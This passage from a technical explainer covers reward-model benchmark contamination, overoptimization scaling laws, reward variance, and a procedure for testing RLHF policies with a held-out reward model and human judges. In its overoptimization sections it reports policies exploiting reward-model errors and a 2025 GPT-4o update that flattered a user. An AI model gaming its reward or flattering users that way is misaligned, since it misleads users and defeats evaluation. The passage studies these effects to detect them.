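| Second series, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 8B, before cleaning | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 8B, after cleaning | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model's score fell more than twice as much as any other model's. It started almost six points ahead of the version without the reversed pairs but ended up below it. Both models began from the same Llama model and shared 26 million training pairs, so the extra reversed pairs are the most likely reason for the difference between them.

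The drops of about five points are a useful baseline. Skywork released its first preference set a month before the JudgeBench paper came out, so the model trained on it is unlikely to have learned JudgeBench's format from copies of the benchmark. It still lost 5.5 points, so removing the string must make the questions somewhat harder for these models even without contamination. This may be because the string usually comes at the end of a response, close to the last token, where the network computes its score. Only the experimental model's additional drop of about eight points needs another explanation.

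Eight points is about 12 of the 154 questions. In total, the experimental model got 21 fewer questions right, and its closest relative 7 fewer. If no question changed from wrong to right for either model, and their changes were independent, the difference of 14 questions would be about 2.6 standard errors. If ten questions had changed from wrong to right for each model, it would be only 1.7. Wang's totals don't show which case is closer to the truth. He also designed the test after becoming suspicious and could have removed many other details, so the result needs repeating with a different alteration.

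Wang presents the result as a possible sign of contamination and calls the design imperfect. The test measures how much a reward model depends on the format of JudgeBench's knowledge questions. A model could acquire that dependence from copied items, reworded items, or unrelated data with similar instructions. The test doesn't show which of these was the source, or whether the model has memorised any MMLU-Pro questions.

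### Skywork's checks

A revised version of the report by Liu and colleagues comes closest to an answer from Skywork. The team had removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a first-turn prompt from any of its benchmarks. It then searched more strictly for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, comparing responses as well as prompts, and had a language model review the matches. It reports that none of the new matches was real contamination. The language model was released later in July 2025 than Wang's post, so this search must have come after the post.

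These checks make direct copying less likely. JudgeBench's instruction is longer than 13 words, so the first filter should have removed any training prompt that contained it word for word. But word matching can miss paraphrases and reordered answer options, as Wang had pointed out. Without the data, outsiders can't confirm that the filters worked as described.

RewardBench 2 offers some evidence in Skywork's favour. It had been public for only about a month when the second series came out, and most of its prompts were new. The Llama model without the reversed pairs scored 84.1, well above its predecessor's 71.8, and adding the reversed pairs raised the score to 86.5. If those pairs had only helped the model with JudgeBench's format, its RewardBench 2 score shouldn't have risen. The experimental model could therefore be a better reward model than its predecessors and still have a JudgeBench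 score that is too high.

### Leaks that a text comparison can't find

The starting model may have been trained on benchmark items, and checking the preference pairs cannot reveal this. If Lambert is right that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on RewardBench prompts, Meta may have used the same prompts to train Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for some of Skywork's reward models.

Wang raised this possibility because Llama did so much better than Qwen3 in the second Skywork series. His gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench come from comparing Qwen3 with the experimental Llama model, which had trained on more pairs. Skywork's results show gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points between models trained on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues found that changing the starting model can cause gaps this large without contamination.

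Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its items, by using its scores to make decisions. Liu and colleagues used RewardBench as a validation set when they chose the loss function for their first Gemma reward model. They trained the model with eight loss functions and kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which scored highest at 93.8. Four others came within half a point, so its lead may have been luck.

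Choosing data in this way can have a larger effect. After releasing the first series, the same team used several language models to filter its preference set down to 66,000 pairs, and the RewardBench scores rose to 94.9 and 96.3. Adding 20,000 pairs from Magpie data it had previously discarded raised them to 95.5 and 96.8. The team withheld these models, partly because it couldn't tell whether the gains came from overfitting or from better rewards. This caution was sensible because more filtering guided by the same benchmark couldn't have answered that question.

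Skywork's second report again recommends watching benchmark scores. It advises developers on a budget to track them while adding curated pairs, and to stop when another million pairs raises them by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. This may save money, but it also turns those benchmarks into validation sets.

Reward model benchmarks can also share problems with the tests later given to the policy. RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, for example, both contain problems from MATH. Suppose a developer chooses a reward model using one of these benchmarks, uses it to pick the best of sixteen policy answers to each MATH problem, and reports the resulting score. If the reward model has learned the solutions to some of these problems, its benchmark score and the policy's MATH score will both rise. This agreement then looks like proof that the benchmark predicts real performance.

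Suppose a reward model picks a correct answer for 60% of new problems and 80% of problems it has seen before. If it has seen a fifth of the test, it scores 64%, four points higher than it would on new problems alone. To avoid this inflation, Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2's prompts with twenty common tests for language models and made sure there was no overlap.

### What each remedy can catch

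No single remedy deals with all three problems: copied items, a starting model that was trained on the benchmark, and repeated tuning on benchmark scores. The table shows what each remedy can do about them.

| Remedy | Copied items | Starting model saw the items | Repeated tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human prompts | Prevents copying before publication | Prevents exposure before publication | No protection |
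| Contamination flags | Reveals it when the data is public | No protection | No protection |
| Altered items | Can reveal dependence on exact wording | Can reveal dependence on exact wording | Catches it only if tuning favoured that wording |
| Private test set | Prevents it while the items stay secret | Prevents it while the items stay secret | Prevents it only if submissions are limited |
| Benchmark newer than the model | Prevents it unless the items reuse old text | Prevents it unless the items reuse old text | Prevents it, because the model is already finished |

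The main advance in RewardBench 2 is its new prompts. About 70% of them are unpublished messages from people who agreed to share their conversations with a chatbot. The safety prompts build on an existing data set, and the developers wrote the prompts that have several right answers, with some help from AI models. New prompts protect less and less against contamination once they are public, because language models can train on them and the next Magpie-style data set can pick them up from those models.

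After Lambert's discovery, the RewardBench leaderboard added a contamination flag to models known to have trained on Skywork's set. But Preference 700K matched more RewardBench prompts than Skywork's set did, and Nectar, another widely used collection, matched 381. Flagging only one data set can therefore make a model look worse than competitors with a similar or larger overlap. Flags also need to cover later models that build on the same data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench built on Skywork's first reward models or used very similar training data.

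Flags also penalise openness, because a developer who keeps the data secret can't be flagged for what is in it. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay what a good car is worth, and honest sellers leave. Wang would label every model on a leaderboard by whether its developer has released the full data and recipe, only the weights, or neither. The labels would show readers how much outsiders can check, without implying that secret data is clean.

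Altered items can reveal contamination even when the developer keeps the training data secret, so they are useful for testing models like Skywork's. They need a control because the change itself may make a question harder. Wang used related models as the control. A stronger test would add models from other teams and several alterations chosen in advance, such as reordered options or a different irrelevant instruction. A model that passes could still have learned the questions well enough to recognise them in any wording.

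Private test sets, such as the leaderboard Wang cites from the data company Scale AI, give the strongest protection against copying. They work well for reward models with public weights, because the organiser can run the model without showing the items to its developer. If the developer offers only an online service, the organiser has to send the items there, and the developer could keep them. Outsiders can't look for wrong labels in a private set, so the organiser has to check the labels carefully. A developer who can submit fifty models and see each score can also still pick one that scored highest by luck.

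Testing a finished model on a newer benchmark avoids that problem, because the model's developer can no longer adjust it in response to the score. RewardBench 2 is therefore more informative about Skywork's first series, released in 2024, than about any reward model developed since the benchmark came out. A benchmark has this advantage only for models finished before its release, so the field regularly needs new benchmarks with new questions.

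### Scores in 2026

Recent scores are high, but the available list is unreliable. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, showed these leaders in June 2026:

| Benchmark | Highest score listed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 | Skywork's experimental Llama model |
| RM-Bench | 96.0 | Skywork's experimental Llama model |
| PPE Preference | 79.8 | Skywork's experimental Llama model |
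| JudgeBench | 93.3 | OpenRS |
| RewardBench 2 | 92.1 | Not named |

The list is clearly incomplete. It gives 57.5 as the highest score on RewardBench 2's questions about precise instructions, although Skywork had reported 67.8 for its experimental model in 2025. The table may therefore be missing higher scores too. Nothing on the site confirms that the developers of OpenRS or the unnamed model kept benchmark items out of their training data.

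If the RewardBench 2 figure is right, the best score rose from 86.5 to 92.1 in about a year, on a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. The rise could be due to better reward models, or to training on the prompts or tuning to the score, which anyone could do during that year. The model whose JudgeBench result Wang questioned still leads on three of the five benchmarks.

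## Judging the trained policy with a separate reward model

A high score on unseen pairs or a new benchmark shows that a reward model ranks existing responses well. The developer still has to check whether the policy trained with it improved, and can't rely on the same reward model for this because training or selection has already favoured the responses it overrates.

### How selection inflates a score

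Suppose we use best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 responses from the policy and selects the one the reward model scores highest. The true quality of the policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 on average.

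To see how much of that is real, a developer can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both means are zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so the selected response has an average true quality of 1.25. An unselected response averages 0, so selection helped, and a perfect judge would have reached only 1.77. But the improvement measured by the reward model's scores is twice the real improvement.

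Now suppose an evaluation reward model that was not used in the selection scores the same response, and its errors also have a variance of 1. If its errors are independent of the first model's, selection does not shift them, and its average score is 1.25, the true quality. If the two models' errors have correlation ρ, the second score contains an average error of 1.25ρ.

| Correlation between the errors | Evaluation score | True quality |
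|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A developer can't determine this error correlation from the scores alone. In the example, the two reward models' scores correlate at 0.5 even when their errors are independent, because both scores partly reflect quality. When the errors correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.75. To distinguish shared errors from agreement about quality, the developer needs an outside measure, such as human judgments.

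The reward model used to train a policy or select its responses still overrates those responses on new prompts. Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model to select a response to every prompt, including new ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy picks up habits that the reward model overrates, such as using bold type, and shows them on prompts it has never seen.

### Two reward models from two halves of the data

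Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied the idea of a train/test split to reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference pairs in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies to maximize the score from the first reward model and, throughout training, also scored them with the second.

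The team trained two series of policies, each in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One series used a 52-billion-parameter reward model to train every policy, while the other used a reward model of the same size as the policy. The team scored every policy with test reward models of all seven sizes, which made 49 combinations per series.

In all cases, the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the test reward model gave the lower score. In one run, they agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model.

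When the curves separate, the training reward model's score can no longer be trusted, but the policy hasn't necessarily started to get worse. In the best-of-16 example, a gap of 1.25 opens up while true quality is rising. Close agreement early in training is ambiguous too, because the training reward model's errors may have been small at that stage, or the test reward model may have shared them.

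Bai and colleagues gave this second possibility as the reason their experiments "are not conclusive". Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who had mostly compared responses from language models of one size. Another test in the same paper shows how reward models can share a failure. Anthropic researchers wrote a pair of responses about US presidential elections. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched and says that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538). The team's reward models strongly preferred the second response. The team suspected that the models failed because they had been trained only on text written by language models. Since neither half of the data contained human-written responses, splitting it couldn't have revealed this weakness.

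Lambert points out that a policy that overoptimizes, unlike a model that overfits, really does get better at its task of earning reward. A test reward model fitted to the other half of the data can detect errors that come from one half's particular pairs, but not preferences that both halves share and users don't. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who claimed to feel like a god that this was "incredibly powerful". He notes that preference data can encourage such flattery if it gives too much weight to supportive answers. A second reward model fitted to labels from the same raters would probably reward the flattery too.

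Human evaluation can have the same weakness. Ziegler and colleagues warned against grading a policy with the labelers who had trained it because a policy could satisfy those labelers without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of four-way choices about sentiment and 46% of those about summaries, well below the researchers' agreement with one another. They published samples of the policy's output so that readers could judge for themselves.

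Bai and colleagues described a test in which people compare versions of the policy saved at several points in training. This test is more rigorous than their own split and keeps the reward models' errors out of the evaluation, though any bias the crowdworkers have remains. It is also slow and expensive, so the team used a second reward model as well.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how true quality changes during optimization requires many human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen, and set aside 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies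 against the proxies, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score throughout.

The team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as a common measure of how far each policy had moved from its starting point. To compute it, one draws responses from the new policy, takes the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each response has become, and averages the results. If the responses are typically about 7.4 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is about 2, because ln 7.4 is about 2. For best-of-N, the team used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.84 for N = 16.

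The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the curves. Each has two constants, α and β, that depend on the reward model. The first row of the table gives the formulas, and the other rows follow from them by calculus.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
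| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-N would peak at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Best-of-16 would achieve about 80% of that gain. The gain would fall back to zero at about 200 billion responses per prompt. With these invented constants, a developer who samples a few dozen responses would not need to worry much about overoptimization. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the policy can keep drifting as long as training continues.

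The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000 and found that its predictions held. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Independent errors like those in the best-of-16 example can't explain the fall, because true quality keeps rising in that example even as the gap between score and quality widens. With N = 1,000, the selected response would score 4.58 and have a true quality of 2.29.

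The experiments also varied the reward model, its data and the policy:

- Larger reward models led to better gold scores. With 90,000 training pairs, the constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so the team could predict the peak for sizes in between.
- More pairs also led to better gold scores and less overoptimization, though the relationship was less tidy. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many pairs improved it substantially.
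- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.
- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

Sources disagree on whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. In these experiments, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization. The team that ran the experiments warned that its result could depend heavily on the training settings, so a developer can't safely assume either answer.

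The formula may also explain why fresh labels help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single reward model. Earlier results fit this only partly. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, people preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout training 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, new labels made no difference.

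A gold model is also easier to imitate than people are. Its labels contain no random mistakes, and the proxies were built on the same GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues mention that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real use. Real policies may go wrong sooner than these curves suggest, and the gold score does not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

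### What later experiments added

Policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, can also be over-optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. These policies therefore also need a separate judge, though GPT-4 has known biases.

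Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) re-examined the irregular relationship between data and overoptimization in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of pairs.

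The theory behind this result treats optimization as picking the best item from a list. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Comparisons can only help a policy choose among responses that they tell it something about, which leads to the limit

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, drifting further can't raise the limit, because the data has no more information to give. The allowance for drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. That is slow growth. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 only doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6.

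For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and plain ln M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to show which is right. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the team drew labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of them. The team chose the best N using gold scores on the same 128 prompts, so the peaks are probably slightly too high. It also reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human labels. A developer can conclude that more data permits more optimization, but p is unknown in practice, and the formula doesn't give a KL limit for a real training run.

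### Does held-out accuracy predict a good policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses per prompt on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, then graded the selected responses. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2, so the benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Scores on the mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

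The 113 reward models ranged from weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark would be less reliable for choosing among a few strong models whose scores differ by a point or two.

The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The worst reward models led to worse policies, but policy scores on nine test tasks levelled off near 60 once the reward models scored above about 50 on the benchmark. The earlier comparison of training epochs showed the same pattern. A policy trained directly on the same preference pairs, without a reward model, had reached 60.3.

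The important exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. When the team trained the Tulu policy with a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, the results dropped sharply, even though both models descend from the same Llama base model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The drop persisted with a smaller KL penalty. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different collections of prompts. The team therefore advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

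These experiments provide little evidence about overoptimization, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which hides any later decline. The team chose these checkpoints using the same nine tasks that produced the reported score, so all the results are probably a little too high.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason accuracy isn't enough. Suppose two reward models rank a policy's responses identically, but one scores them between −1 and 1 and the other between −0.1 and 0.1. Their accuracy and best-of-N picks are the same, but the second provides almost no training signal for reinforcement learning because its scores differ so little.

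The team measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores among responses the policy is likely to write to one prompt. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the team first puts the reward models on a common scale. A model can still have low variance after that if its large score differences occur only for responses the policy almost never writes. The team proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so it doubles if the variance is an eighth as large.

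To test the theory, the team trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a large reward model's scores as the true reward. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback collection, and made an artificial one that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The table shows the reward models from three of the five mixtures, the artificial model and the true reward.

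| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

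After one epoch of policy training, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

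The negative correlations don't justify preferring inaccurate reward models, because they rest on a handful of models, one of which was made to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The imperfect models' advantage was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. The best reward model depended on the policy, as Malik and colleagues also found. Low variance may also explain some of their mismatches, though neither study tested that directly.

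In the two accuracy columns, a reward model fitted only to UltraFeedback responses ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Accuracy on a benchmark or an old test set can therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model judges a developer's current policy.

### A procedure for training and testing a policy

The reward model used in training should come from the same line of models as the policy, so that it trains the policy well. The evaluation reward model, which isn't used to train the policy, mainly needs to make different errors from the training reward model.

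1. Divide the labelled prompts between the two reward models, keeping all pairs from one prompt together, and reserve a third set of prompts for testing the policy. Giving up half the pairs may cost less than it seems. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 300,000 pairs to 150,000 gives back about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.
2. Fit the evaluation reward model to its own pairs, starting from another developer's base model. Use labels from different raters if possible. Include responses from the policy at several stages of training, because those are the ones it will have to judge.
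3. Look for shared errors on a few hundred new pairs where several people agree about the better response. If each reward model is wrong on 20% of them and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Pairs with disputed or wrong labels would make the overlap look larger than it is.
4. Save the policy at regular intervals, have each version answer the reserved prompts, and score the answers with both reward models. To make the scores comparable, shift and scale each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
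5. Fix a stopping rule before training begins. One reasonable rule is to stop when two versions in a row fail to beat the best evaluation score so far by more than two standard errors, and to keep the version with that best score.
6. Have people compare the chosen version with the starting policy and with an earlier version. They should not be the people whose labels trained either reward model, and they should see the responses in random order.

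The next table uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. If the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 1 across 1,000 reserved prompts, two standard errors are about 0.06.

| Version | Training reward model | Evaluation reward model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Start |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Continue |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.15 | Continue |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.35 | Continue |
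| 4 | 2.50 | 1.34 | First failure to improve |
| 5 | 2.85 | 1.22 | Stop and keep version 3 |

A developer who looked only at the training score would have chosen version 5. One who stopped as soon as the two scores separated would have kept version 1 and lost much of the improvement. The rule still depends on the evaluation reward model being accurate. If it shares an error with the training reward model, both scores can keep rising while the policy gets worse, and only the human comparison in step 6 can reveal that.

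With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. That is enough to confirm a clear improvement over the starting policy, but usually not enough to tell consecutive versions apart. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 2,400 comparisons. If people prefer version 1 to version 3 by more than the margin, the developer should go back to version 1 and collect labels on the responses that both reward models scored too highly.

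Version 3 was chosen partly by its evaluation score, so the reported figure should be the result of the human comparison. If people's votes also decided which version to keep, the figure should come from a new round of human comparisons.

An evaluation reward model becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who consults it across dozens of training runs gradually tunes the policy to its errors, just as repeated tuning can overfit a validation set. Some developers train against several reward models at once, which can reduce overoptimization, but none of those models can then serve as an independent evaluator. Human comparisons can be used first for evaluation and then for training. Ziegler and colleagues used theirs to measure the current policy, then added them to the reward model's training data. After that, the same comparisons can't be used to test a policy trained with the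 new reward model.
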